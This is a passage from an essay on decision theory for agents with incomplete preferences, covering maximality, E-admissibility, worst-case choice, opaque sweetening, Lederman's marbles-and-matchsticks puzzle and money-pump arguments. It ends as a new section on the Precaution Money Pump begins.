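Wald's ordering is the most cautious case of Bewley's, because a rule has lower risk than another in every state exactly when it has lower expected risk under every prior. An agent who can exclude some priors ranks more pairs. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a counterpart of Wald's theorem for these smaller sets of priors. For a convex set that includes its boundary, if a policy is not best under any prior in the set, then some other policy, or a lottery over other policies, has higher expected utility under all of them.

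An agent with many priors can also avoid dominated rules, so the theorem does not show that a rational agent must have a single prior. Nor does it give a reason to adopt one prior rather than another. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, therefore argues that complete class theorems constrain what anyone should believe only very weakly.

### Four policies and three rules for choosing

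A partial ranking still has to lead to a choice. Consider four policies with two scores each.

| Policy | First score | Second score | Maximality | E-admissibility | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | permitted | permitted | no |
| B | 0 | 10 | permitted | permitted | no |
| C | 4 | 4 | permitted | no | selected |
| D | 3 | 3 | no | no | no |

We can read the scores in three ways. They may be utilities on two scales of value that the agent takes seriously, as in Dubra and colleagues' theorem. They may be utilities on one scale in two states of the world whose probabilities she does not know, as in Bewley's model. Or the columns may be Wald's states, where a policy's risk is 10 minus its score, so A has risks of 0 and 10 and C has a risk of 6 in both states. On all three readings, C is better than D and every other pair is unranked.

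**Maximality** permits a policy if the agent prefers no available alternative to it. She prefers C to D, so maximality rules out D and leaves A, B and C.

**E-admissibility**, which the philosopher Isaac Levi formulated, permits a policy only if it is best under at least one of the agent's functions. If the first score has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the second has a weight of 1 − w, then A is worth 10w, B is worth 10(1 − w), and C is worth 4. One of A and B is always worth at least 5, so C is never best.

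**Worst-case choice**, or Γ-maximin, selects the policy whose lowest expected score is highest. A and B can both fall to 0 and D always scores 3, so the rule selects C, whose lowest expected score is 4.

Schervish and colleagues use A, B and C to distinguish the same three rules, with scores a tenth of the size and a probability of the first state between 0.25 and 0.75. The verdicts do not change, because A and B can still be worth as little as 2.5 on the larger scale. If the agent narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, however, A and B are always worth at least 4.5, so she prefers both to C, and all three rules reject C.

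#### Adding a coin

The first two rules agree if the committee may toss a coin between A and B. The toss has an expected score of 5 in both columns, which is higher than C's score in each, so maximality now rejects C as well. Schervish and colleagues cite a theorem by the statistician Peter Walley that maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options if the agent can choose any lottery over her options and her set of probabilities is convex and includes its boundary. They also give an example in which part of the boundary is missing and the two rules permit different options.

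A similar result holds for sets of utility functions, but Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points out that functions in Dubra and colleagues' set may show a tie where the agent has a strict preference. Suppose we add a policy that scores (10, 2). The agent prefers it to A, but A still ties for best on the first scale, so a careless use of E-admissibility would permit A. Evren gives conditions under which every function preserves the agent's strict preferences. The maximal lotteries in a convex set are then exactly those that are best under some function. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, handles the same kind of problem by discarding dominated options before applying any other rule.

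### The case for each rule

Maximality depends only on the agent's preferences. It rules out a policy only if she prefers another available policy to it, and without the coin she prefers no available policy to C. Removing other options never makes a permitted policy impermissible, and adding an option does so only if she prefers the new option to that policy.

E-admissibility is less stable in this respect. When only A and C are available, it permits C, because C is best whenever w is below 0.4. When B is added, it rejects C, even though the agent does not prefer B to C. Its defenders can reply that adding B changes the case for C. On every weighting the agent considers, either A or B now beats C by at least one point, so C is never best, even if she does not know which of the two beats it.

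That is a good argument against C only if she can act on it. She can if a coin is available and she accepts expected utility on each scale, and then, by Walley's theorem, there is no dispute. If the committee can't use a coin, perhaps because the law requires it to give reasons for its choice, knowing that one of the others is better is little help to someone who can't tell which, and it seems right to leave C on the list, as maximality does.

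E-admissibility also depends on more than the ranking. Suppose a policy that scores (6, 6) replaces C. If the agent's set contains only the two original scales, this policy is never best, because A scores 10 on one scale and B scores 10 on the other. If the set also contains weighted averages of the two, the policy is best at equal weights, where A and B each score 5. Adding the averages changes none of the agent's preferences between policies, so two agents with identical preferences can differ in which policies E-admissibility permits. Schervish and colleagues count this sensitivity in the rule's favour, because choices from three or more options can then reveal features of the agent's set of probabilities that pairwise comparisons cannot.

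Worst-case choice is the most decisive of the three rules because it ranks all policies. Troffaes describes it as the best an agent can do in a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities to hurt her. C may be the right choice for a committee that has to guarantee every patient some minimum. Outside such cases, the rule has three serious faults.

The first concerns independence. The rule prefers C to A because their worst cases are 4 and 0. But if a coin toss decides between A and B, the result is (5, 5), while a toss between C and B gives (2, 7), so the rule prefers the toss involving A. This kind of reversal can cause trouble when choices are made in sequence. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld compared the two rules in sequential problems and argued for E-admissibility.

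The worst-case rule has another fault when the two columns are scales of value. Adding 5 to every score on the second scale changes no comparison on that scale, and maximality and E-admissibility still permit the same policies. But the worst cases are now 5 for A, 0 for B, 4 for C and 3 for D, so the worst-case rule selects A. The rule therefore makes sense for conflicting values only if the agent can say how a score on one scale compares with a score on the other, which she often could not do in the first place. The problem doesn't arise when the columns are uncertain states and all the scores are on a single utility scale.

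Worst-case choice also doesn't show how much the agent knows, because it usually picks one option even if she knows nothing at all. Troffaes notes that under both maximality and E-admissibility, the list of permitted options shrinks as her beliefs become more definite.

A fourth rule, interval dominance, compares policies by their ranges of scores instead of function by function. It rejects a policy only if its highest expected score is below another policy's lowest. For the doubtful member, the expected score of L ranges from 13 to 14 and that of L⁺ from 13.05 to 14.06. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance wrongly permits L even when L⁺ is available, though L⁺ is better at every figure she accepts.

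### What if almost everything is permitted?

Adding a function to an agent's set can remove preferences but never create any. If the set is wide enough, maximality permits nearly every policy. DiGiovanni discusses an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who compares a charity that distributes bednets against malaria with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Bednets save lives, but they may also affect population growth, and through it natural resources, wild animals, innovation and perhaps the long-run survival of civilisation. Someone who cares about all consequences equally, however distant, will find that the bednets do more harm than good under some plausible way of weighing these effects. Maximality then permits giving to either charity. Some philosophers conclude that beliefs this indefinite must be a mistake.

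A related complaint is that a single member of the set can determine which policies are permitted. Suppose a clinic consults a hundred advisers. Ninety-nine expect L to give the average patient ten more good years than Q, and one expects Q to give a day more than L. Maximality permits Q. If new evidence then shifts the last adviser's estimate two days toward L, the clinic strictly prefers L, though the case for it has hardly changed. The problem is worse if nobody can say whether the hundredth adviser is competent enough to consult. DiGiovanni grants that the boundaries of an agent's set are usually vague, and here the verdict depends on where the boundary falls.

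The other two rules don't avoid this problem. With only two options, E-admissibility also permits Q, because Q is best according to one adviser. Worst-case choice does even worse if we measure each option by how many more years it gives than Q. L's worst case is then a loss of one day and Q's is zero, so the rule selects Q because of the dissenting adviser's estimate alone.

#### DiGiovanni's replies

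DiGiovanni argues that maximality is not permissive about everyday aims, because no reasonable set of beliefs includes a probability distribution on which walking blindly into the road is safer than using the pavement. If the rule gives little guidance to someone who wants to improve the entire future, he thinks the problem is arguably that the aim is so ambitious. He also allows that another rule for indefinite beliefs may give such a person more guidance. Deciding what we should believe based on the guidance we would like would be motivated reasoning.

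He adds that a judgement about total consequences need not be a judgement about what to do. When maximality permits several policies, the agent can choose between them on other grounds, such as a duty not to harm people or to address ongoing atrocities. She can also spend time thinking about how to choose. This seems more sensible to him than picking an arbitrary number and treating it as her belief.

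This answer is reasonable for a clinic, which can also consider its promises and its budget. It is less help to an agent who cares only about total consequences, because she has no other grounds for choosing. It also doesn't fully answer the complaint about the hundredth adviser. Maximality also permits L, so the clinic may follow the other ninety-nine, but it may equally choose Q because the forms are shorter. Many people will feel that near-unanimous advice should count for more than that.

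### Giving the members of the set different weight

In 2025 and 2026, several critics of maximality proposed keeping the set but no longer requiring its members to be unanimous. The simplest proposal is to ignore a small margin of members near the edge of the set. This solves the problem of the hundredth adviser, though someone still has to decide how wide that margin should be. It does little for the example of the two charities, where members in the middle of the set disagree.

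Other proposals use the size of the disagreement. Nakamura and Yanagita characterise a class of complete preferences that, when there is just one set of probabilities, compare X and Y by averaging the smallest and largest expected advantage of X over Y. X is preferred if the average is positive. For the hundred advisers, the extremes are a loss of one day and a gain of ten years, so the average is a gain of just under five years and L is preferred.

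Transitivity no longer holds. Suppose an agent has no idea which of three states is true, so her set contains every probability distribution over them.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| G | 4 | 4 | 4 |

E's advantage over F ranges from −2 to 3, which averages 0.5, so she prefers E to F. F's advantage over G has the same range, so she prefers F to G. But G's advantage over E ranges from −1 to 4, which averages 1.5, so she prefers G to E. Nakamura and Yanagita impose a weakened form of transitivity, but it only prevents reversals between options whose payoffs don't vary by state, so it allows this cycle.

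We could instead compare the midpoints of the policies' ranges. These are 4.5 for F, 4 for G and 2.5 for E, and because each policy has a single number, there can be no cycle. One version calculates a degree of preference by dividing the difference between two midpoints by the sum of the two ranges' half-widths. With weights from 0.25 to 0.75 in the four-policy table, A ranges from 2.5 to 7.5 and C is always 4, so A is better than C to a degree of (5 − 4) / 2.5 = 0.4. Small changes at the edge of the set then change the degree of preference only slightly, except at the point where the comparison switches to a strict preference.

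This repair violates independence. Suppose a flood would lower the agent's score by 5 points in state 2 whichever policy she adopts. E now scores (5, 0, 0), with a midpoint of 2.5, and F scores (2, 2, 2), with a midpoint of 2. She has switched from F to E because of a loss that is the same under both. Defenders can say that a policy should be judged by the total outcome it is part of, and that maximality's sudden jumps are harder to accept than this violation. But a clinic would then have to know about every unrelated risk its patients face before it could compare two treatments.

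DiGiovanni's own objection to weighting is more basic. If the agent had good reasons for weighting the members of her set, she would have used them when she formed it. Intuitions about the weights usually conflict in the same way as intuitions about the original question. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because they depend on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we know nothing else. The chance that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2 if we spread our belief evenly over side length, but 1/4 if we spread it evenly over face area.

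The objection is convincing against weights that have no basis, including those in the midpoint rules, since the extremes of a range don't indicate how seriously to take them. It is weaker when the agent has more information than a single set can represent. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) gives the example of an urn containing black and white balls in unknown proportions, from which nine of fifteen draws were black. One bet pays $15 on black and loses $10 on white, so it is worth taking if the chance of black is above 40 percent. Another bet has the same odds but pays $1.5 million and loses $1 million. The draws are enough to reject a figure of 40 percent at the 10 percent significance level, a fairly lax standard of evidence. Hill thinks a sensible person might accept the small bet on that basis and have no settled preference about the large one.

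Bewley's model cannot accommodate her if her utility is proportional to money, because independence then requires her to judge both bets the same way. Hill's model can, because it sorts beliefs by how confident the agent is in them and lets the stakes determine how confident she must be in a belief to rely on it. When little is at stake, she considers only the probabilities that fit all the beliefs she holds with at least modest confidence. As the stakes rise, she sets aside the less secure beliefs, so she prefers one option only if it does better under a larger set of probabilities. An outlying probability can therefore block a preference only when the stakes are high enough to include it in the set. A colleague who reasons this way might prefer L to Q for the next patient, on the evidence of one small trial, and still be unable to rank them as standing policies for ten thousand patients.

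## Does a small bonus settle the choice when outcomes are uncertain?

Maximality and E-admissibility both rule out an option if another one scores higher on every function in the agent's set. Several philosophers dispute this rule in a choice that Hare (2010) described in *Take the sugar*.

Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* uses two holidays to present the problem. An agent has a preferential gap between a skiing holiday in the Alps (A) and a beach holiday (B), and the gap remains if $20 is added to either one. Out of her sight, someone tosses a fair coin to decide how to place a voucher for each holiday in two closed boxes. If the coin lands heads, the skiing voucher goes into the larger box and the beach voucher into the regular one, and if it lands tails, the vouchers are swapped. Either way, $20 is added to the larger box, and the agent may take one box home.

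| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | A + $20 | B + $20 |
| Regular box | B | A |

Must she take the larger box? Philosophers call this the problem of opaque sweetening, because she can't see which holiday the bonus will sweeten.

### The same chances of better prizes

Each box gives her a 50 percent chance of skiing and a 50 percent chance of the beach, and the larger box also gives her $20. If all that matters about a gamble is its possible outcomes and how likely they are, the larger box is better.

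Her utility functions agree. For any function u in her set, the larger box's expected utility exceeds the regular box's by

½[u(A + $20) − u(A)] + ½[u(B + $20) − u(B)].

Both brackets are positive because she prefers each holiday with $20 to the same holiday without it. Whether u ranks skiing above the beach doesn't matter, since each box offers a chance of either holiday.

Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) explains Hare's further argument from reasons. Suppose somebody asks the agent why she chose her box. If she took the larger box, she can mention the $20. If she took the regular box, she can't cite the chance to ski, because the other box offered the same chance.

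Hare calls the theory behind this answer prospectism. It applies E-admissibility to the coherent completions of the agent's preferences, which are the utility functions that keep all her preferences and fill in the gaps. Hare cautiously endorses it, and Wlodek Rabinowicz defends a similar principle.

### No preference, however the coin landed

If the coin landed heads, the larger box holds skiing plus $20 and the regular box holds the beach, and she has no preference between those. If it landed tails, the larger box holds the beach plus $20 and the regular box holds skiing, and again she has no preference. So she knows that if she could look inside both boxes, she would not prefer the contents of the larger one. It seems odd that she should have to prefer the larger box just because she can't look.

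Deferentialism is the theory that she may adopt the attitude she would have with full information. In Hare's formal version, the agent may use a different utility function for each state of the world. For heads, she might assign 0 to skiing, 10 to the beach and 1 to the $20. For tails, she might swap the values of skiing and the beach. The larger box then scores 1 and the regular box 10 however the coin landed, so she may take the regular box. Hare presented both theories but sided with prospectism.

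Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argues that a small bonus need not settle the choice. In her example, a donor is choosing between two programmes that are on a par: meals for homeless people and arts in a poor school. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which and has to deliver cash. A man with a heavy suitcase is walking east, and the donor could give him a lift. Driving east ranks higher on every value function, but Schoenfield holds that the donor may still drive west.

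Her reason is that expected value matters only as a guide to value. The donor knows that driving east will not lead to a better outcome than driving west. She calls insisting on driving east anyway an "expected-value fetish". She concludes that an agent need not choose an option just because all the functions in the set rank it highest, which would undermine every decision theory that relies on their agreement.

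Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion from a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an option if no alternative has a preferred outcome in any state of the world. They consider it a modest principle related to the dominance principles that nearly everyone accepts, and they reject prospectism because it violates Competitiveness.

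Doody doubts the comparison with dominance. When preferences are complete, an option that is never worse than another is at least as good in every state, but when preferences have gaps, the two options may be unranked in every state. Doody also points out that evidential decision theory, a well-known version of expected utility theory, lets agents choose what they know to be worse. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected you to leave behind the thousand dollars next to it. Taking both always gets you a thousand more than taking just the closed box. Evidential decision theory still recommends leaving the thousand, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. That theory may be wrong, but Schoenfield can't assume that every theory of expected value respects her principle.

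Prospectists and deferentialists disagree about how the two boxes compare before anyone adds the $20. Prospectists say that the agent should be indifferent between them, because they offer the same prizes with the same chances. If she is indifferent, and she prefers the larger box with $20 to the larger box without it, she must also prefer the larger box with $20 to the regular box. Deferentialists say that the two original boxes are unranked, like the holidays inside them, so adding $20 to one need not make her prefer it.

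### Paying to avoid a roll of the die

Doody gives a case that is harder for prospectists to handle. The agent can now either pay $2.50 out of the bonus to be sure of the larger box or roll a die. If the die lands on 1, she gets the regular box. Otherwise, she gets the larger box for free.

| Choice | Heads, die 1 | Heads, die 2–6 | Tails, die 1 | Tails, die 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 |
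| Roll | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 |

Both choices give equal chances of the two holidays. Paying leaves her with $17.50 for certain, while rolling gives her $16.67 on average, so prospectism requires her to pay if she values small sums at their average. But rolling never gives her something she likes less than what paying would have given her, and five times out of six it gives her something she likes more. Doody finds it hard to believe that rolling is irrational.

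A prospectist can reply that how often an option does better is a poor guide to how good it is. Rolling gains $2.50 five times out of six and loses $17.50 the other time. When it loses, it also changes the holiday, but it is as likely to replace the beach with skiing as the reverse. Anyone who accepts that those swaps cancel out should pay rather than roll. The case therefore makes prospectism look stranger but gives little new reason to reject it.

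### A sure loss and a vote

Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, objects that prospectism permits too much. Suppose the agent owns A⁺, which is skiing plus $20. Like the clinic that moved from L⁺ to Q and then to L, she may swap A⁺ for B and then B for A, because a different completion of her preferences permits each swap. She then pays a small fee to swap A for A⁺, which she prefers. She now has what she started with, minus the fee. The pump is "weak" because she could have refused either of the first two swaps. Peterson thinks a theory of rationality should not even permit a series of choices that the agent knows will lead to a sure loss.

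The swaps involve no uncertainty, though, and deferentialism permits them too. Peterson's argument is about incomplete preferences in general, so it doesn't help anyone choose between the two theories.

Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, tries to repair prospectism by having the completions vote. Her preference for A⁺ over A leaves three possible strict rankings of the options:

- A⁺, B, A
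- B, A⁺, A
- A⁺, A, B

Kaivanto suggests the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. A⁺ gets 5 points, B gets 3 and A gets 1, so the agent keeps A⁺ and the pump never starts. To stay immune, she must not change voting rules along the way or break ties by chance.

This method works only by filling the gaps in her preferences, and it fills them arbitrarily. The vote puts B above A, although she has no preference between them. If the third option had been B⁺ instead of A⁺, the same count would have put A above B. So whether skiing ranks above the beach depends on which holiday happened to come with a bonus. Kaivanto treats the vote as an inference about preferences the agent has but does not yet know. That may suit someone who is unsure what she wants, but an agent with a real gap has no hidden preference to infer.

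### Chances against states

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe the conflict as one between two principles.

**Stochastic Dominance** requires you to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to give you something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome, more likely. For example, a coin toss that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails is better than one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though it pays less on tails.

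**Statewise Maximality** permits you not to prefer a gamble if you may rationally lack a preference for its outcome in every state.

Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer the larger box, while Statewise Maximality lets her have no preference. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance, first addressing the idea that she may defer to her better-informed self. Two gambles on the same coin toss both give her skiing, but one adds $20 on heads and the other adds $20 on tails. She knows that she will not be indifferent between them once she sees the coin, but she clearly should be indifferent now. So she can't adopt every attitude she expects to have later, and deferentialists need to explain why she can adopt a lack of preference.

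They also have an answer to the charge of fetishism. Suppose the agent likes skiing for the adventure and the beach for the relaxation. The adventure is a reason to take the larger box if the coin lands heads and the regular box if it lands tails. The chances are equal, so these reasons cancel out, and so do the reasons based on relaxation. Only the $20 remains, which is part of the outcome and something she cares about. She can take the larger box for the $20 without valuing expected value.

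#### Swapping one prize at a time

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly that the agent should be indifferent between the two original boxes. The argument needs a third outcome that is worse than both holidays in every way, such as no holiday at all. Here are four gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Skiing | Beach | Nothing |
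| G₂ | Nothing | Beach | Skiing |
| G₃ | Beach | Nothing | Skiing |
| G₄ | Beach | Skiing | Nothing |

Swapping skiing and getting nothing between states 1 and 3 turns G₁ into G₂. Skiing is better than getting nothing in every respect, and the states are equally likely, so it shouldn't matter to her which one she skis in, and she should be indifferent between G₁ and G₂. Swapping the beach and getting nothing between states 1 and 2 turns G₂ into G₃, and swapping skiing and getting nothing between states 2 and 3 turns G₃ into G₄. She should be indifferent to these swaps too, so by transitivity she should be indifferent between G₁ and G₄.

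G₁ and G₄ both give her nothing in state 3, and the sure-thing principle lets her ignore a state in which two gambles have the same outcome. In the other two states, G₁ gives her skiing in one and the beach in the other, and G₄ does the reverse, just like the two boxes before the bonus. If she is indifferent between them, she must prefer whichever one then gets the $20.

To resist this argument, a deferentialist has to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle, or the claim that she should not care which of two equally likely states brings her the skiing. None of these is attractive. Neighbouring gambles in the table never require her to compare skiing with the beach in any state, so the gap in her preferences between the holidays gives her no reason to object to a step. Doody uses a similar argument and thinks that those who defend the regular box should probably give up transitivity.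 That is a lot to give up to permit leaving $20 behind, and the case for taking the larger box seems to me stronger.

The objection to the larger box also weakens when the agent chooses a policy for several rounds. Suppose she will face the boxes twice, with a new toss each time. If one toss lands heads and the other tails, always taking the larger box gives her both holidays and $40, while always taking the regular box gives her only the holidays. She prefers the first result, so it is no longer true that she will have no preference however the coins land. If a single toss settles both rounds, the original objection still applies.

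### Marbles and matchsticks

*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) presents a separate puzzle that remains even for someone who takes the larger box. Mira loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. She always wants more of each, but she has no settled rate of exchange between them. If she is offered four matchsticks for two marbles, she does not rank the trade against keeping what she has, and the same is true if she is offered four marbles for two matchsticks.

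Lederman then offers her both trades on the toss of a coin, in what he calls the Hard Game.

| Coin | Matchsticks | Marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +4 | −2 |
| Tails | −2 | +4 |

On average, the game gives her one extra matchstick and one extra marble. She would gladly accept those as a gift. But she does not prefer either of the game's actual prizes to what she has, so it is hard to see why she should prefer the game.

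The second thought relies on a principle Lederman calls **Negative Dominance**: if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. It applies to people who, like Mira, neither enjoy nor dislike gambling for its own sake.

Negative Dominance conflicts with two other principles. The first is that if a gamble's prizes differ only in matchsticks, or only in marbles, Mira should be indifferent between the gamble and its average prize. This follows almost directly from her attitudes, since she is neutral about risk and, for small numbers, values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last. The second is Independence, which implies that replacing part of a gamble with something she likes equally well makes the whole no better or worse.

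Write each prize as (matchsticks, marbles), so that what she has now is (0, 0). The argument goes as follows:

1. A fair toss to win or lose four matchsticks averages zero, so she is indifferent between it and (0, 0). The same is true of a toss for four marbles.
2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of playing either toss. That is a four-sided die with prizes (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
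3. Improve two of the prizes by adding four marbles to (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to (0, −4). The die now offers (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4), and she prefers it to (0, 0).
4. Two of the new prizes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks. She is indifferent between an even chance of them and their average, (−2, 4).
5. The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles, and their average is (4, −2).
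6. By Independence, she can replace each pair with its average. The improved die is then as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the Hard Game.
7. So she must prefer the Hard Game to (0, 0), although she prefers neither of its prizes to (0, 0). This violates Negative Dominance.

Unlike Hare's problem, the Hard Game does not depend on which prize goes with which side of the coin, because swapping heads and tails leaves Mira in the same position. Negative Dominance is also consistent with her preferring Hare's larger box, since that box may contain skiing plus $20 and the regular box may contain plain skiing. Lederman favours the larger box and still finds the Hard Game puzzling.

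Choosing the regular box is harder to defend. Competitiveness permits Mira to refuse the Hard Game, but it also has implausible results for much simpler gambles. Suppose one coin toss loses her four matchsticks on heads and wins her four matchsticks on tails, while another loses her two marbles on heads and wins her four marbles on tails. The first gamble is worth nothing to her, and the second is worth a free marble. But if she has no preference between the two outcomes on heads or between the two on tails, which Lederman finds plausible, Competitiveness permits her to choose the first.

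Deferentialism even lets her refuse a coin toss that would win her a hundred matchsticks on heads and lose her one on tails. It allows her to judge heads on a scale where matchsticks count for almost nothing, and tails on a scale where they count for almost everything. Nobody who values matchsticks evenly and is neutral about risk should refuse this toss.

### Three ways out

One option is to drop Negative Dominance. Anyone who represents preferences with a set of expected utility functions has to do so, given how Mira values each item, and Francis and Gustafsson are happy to. They imagine a job offer with a choice of contracts. One pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and holidays evenly would presumably prefer the first contract to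 the toss, because it is better on average on both. She might do so without preferring it to either of the toss's possible outcomes on its own.

Lederman grants that this response keeps a powerful theory, but he asks why Mira must prefer a game when she prefers none of its prizes to what she has. One explanation is that "better than" is vague. Suppose a marble is worth m and a matchstick s, both positive. The two prizes are then worth 4s − 2m and 4m − 2s more than what she has. These add up to 2s + 2m, which is positive, so at least one of them is positive at any rate of exchange. It is therefore definite that at least one prize is better than what she has, although it may be indefinite which. Lederman notes that those who think betterness itself has gaps cannot use this explanation.

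One option is to drop Independence. In the companion paper *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with a fairly strong theory of choice. The theory includes Stochastic Dominance and values a gamble at its average whenever the agent can rank all its prizes. Mira must then accept a toss that wins her four of each item or loses her two of each. The Hard Game has the same average, but she may still refuse it because its prizes trade one item for the other.

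The drawback is that the argument above has to fail somewhere, most plausibly at step 6. Mira would be indifferent between each pair of prizes and its average, but not between the two gambles built from them. People who reject Independence usually do so to allow for risk aversion, but Mira is not risk-averse. Lederman has no explanation of why Independence should fail for her.

This response also looks worse for policies than for single choices. Suppose Mira can play the Hard Game a hundred times and settle up at the end. She gains both marbles and matchsticks if the coin lands heads between 34 and 66 times, which has a probability of about 99.9 percent. She can prefer the policy of always playing without violating Negative Dominance, because she prefers nearly all of its likely results to what she has. But if she considers the games one at a time and refuses each one on the basis of Negative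 Dominance, she will almost certainly end up with fewer marbles and fewer matchsticks than if she had played them all.

One response is to require that rational preferences be complete. If Mira had a fixed rate of exchange, she would prefer at least one of the Hard Game's prizes to what she has, and we could keep all the principles. Lederman thinks the puzzle should make us somewhat more confident that rational preferences are complete, but not much more. Suppose that four marbles for two matchsticks is neither better nor worse for Mira than what she has, nor exactly as good, and that she knows this. If we told her to form a preference anyway, she could fairly ask what reason she has to favour either option.

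Lederman also doubts that we can learn much about the prizes from problems with gambles. We can rank bundles of dollar bills by counting them, even if nobody can say which of two casino bets is worth more. Similarly, the ranking of whole lives or outcomes might have gaps for reasons unrelated to gambles, even if those gaps make things awkward for people who have to gamble on them. He leaves open which of the three ways out to take.

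## Can an agent with unranked options be led into a sure loss?

Maximality permitted the clinic to move from L⁺ to Q and later from Q to L, but together the two moves shortened the life of every patient treated afterward by a month. The committee can say in its defense that it did not know the second move was coming. To show that a gap in someone's preferences is irrational, a critic needs a series of offers that would leave the agent worse off even if she knew about all of them from the start.

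A money pump is a series of trades in which the agent follows her own preferences at each step and ends up paying for something she could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* retells the first example, from 1955, in which a newly hired academic holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, which has less prestige for only slightly more money. For the same reason, she prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays much more. The dean charges her $20 to swap to the assistant post, $20 to swap to the associate post and $20 to swap back to the full professorship. She ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less.

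If she knew the dean's plan, she could stop after one swap and keep the assistant post. Gustafsson therefore also discusses a version in which foresight does not help. The dean first offers to end the meeting and let her keep the full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he offers the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps the full professorship for free.

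She works out what to do by backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first. If she reached that choice, she would accept the assistant post. Refusing the associate post would therefore leave her with the assistant post, so she would accept the associate post. This means that refusing to pay would leave her with the associate post. She prefers the full professorship even at a cost of $20, so she pays $20 for the contract she already had.

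Gustafsson calls a pump **forcing** if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. In a **non-forcing** pump, going along is never irrational, but the agent could also rationally refuse at some step. The dean's second scheme is forcing.

Gustafsson thinks it makes no difference that few people need to worry about meeting such a dean, because whether someone is rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet. If her preferences would force her into an irrational loss in some possible situation, he counts them as irrational in every situation.

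### Swapping a voucher and buying it back

The academic's preferences are circular, which is a different fault from having a gap. To see whether a gap can lead to a sure loss, suppose the agent who cannot rank a skiing holiday (A) against a beach holiday (B) owns the skiing voucher. Let A⁻ be skiing with $5 less, A⁻⁻ skiing with $10 less, and B⁻ the beach with $5 less. These sums are too small to make her able to rank the two holidays, so she has no preference between any version of skiing and any version of the beach.

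In the Single-Souring Money Pump, a trader offers her the beach voucher for her skiing voucher. If she accepts, he then offers her the skiing voucher back for the beach voucher and $5. She knows about both offers in advance.

Her preferences allow the swap, because she does not prefer A to B, and the buy-back, because she does not prefer B to A⁻. If she accepts both, she ends up with the voucher she started with and $5 less.

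The trader cannot count on the $5, though, because she may keep the beach voucher after the swap. He would then have exchanged one holiday for another, which may not be in his interest, and she would have no reason to complain. This money pump is non-forcing, like Peterson's weak money pump.

#### Where did she go wrong?

Gustafsson assumes that making both the swap and the buy-back is irrational if she knew what she was facing. He also assumes that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice, provided the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational. If each choice were rational when she made it, a rule against the whole sequence could not guide her at any moment, because nobody makes a sequence of choices all at once.

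When she paid $5 to buy back the skiing voucher, she could no longer have it for free. She could have the beach, or skiing for $5, and she had no preference between them. Gustafsson's defense of the buy-back relies on **Decision-Tree Separability**, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree the agent can still reach from it. The free skiing voucher is therefore a sunk cost. He adds that she should regret the swap, because that was when she gave up something she prefers to what she ended up with.

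One could still say that the swap is irrational only if she later buys the voucher back. Gustafsson defended that view in 2016 but has since rejected it, because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on something that has not happened yet. Whether the swap is rational may depend on her predictions about her later choices, but it cannot depend on the choices themselves. He concludes that the swap is irrational whether or not she buys the voucher back.

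This gives him a precaution principle for cases where you can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and a soured version of X. If you prefer X to the soured version but don't prefer Y to it, and you know that you face these choices, then rationality requires you to take X.

*Money-Pump Arguments* also gives a more general rule, which compares the outcomes an agent could reach after each option if none of her later choices is irrational. An option is irrational if at least one of its possible outcomes is worse than one of the alternative's, and none of the alternative's possible outcomes is worse than any of its own.

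An agent who follows either rule keeps her skiing voucher, and the trader gets nothing. But the rules do not always protect her. In the Dual-Souring Money Pump, she has to choose between two routes, and neither rule favours one over the other. The first leads to a choice between A⁻ and B, so she may end up with A⁻ when she could have had A. The second leads to a choice between A and B⁻, so she may end up with B⁻ when she could have had B. The trader still cannot rely on getting any money, because the agent may choose B on the first route or A on the second, and pay nothing.

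### The Precaution Money Pump

In Gustafsson's main argument, the agent's caution works against her. The agent starts with A, and a trader makes her up to four offers, stopping if she accepts one.

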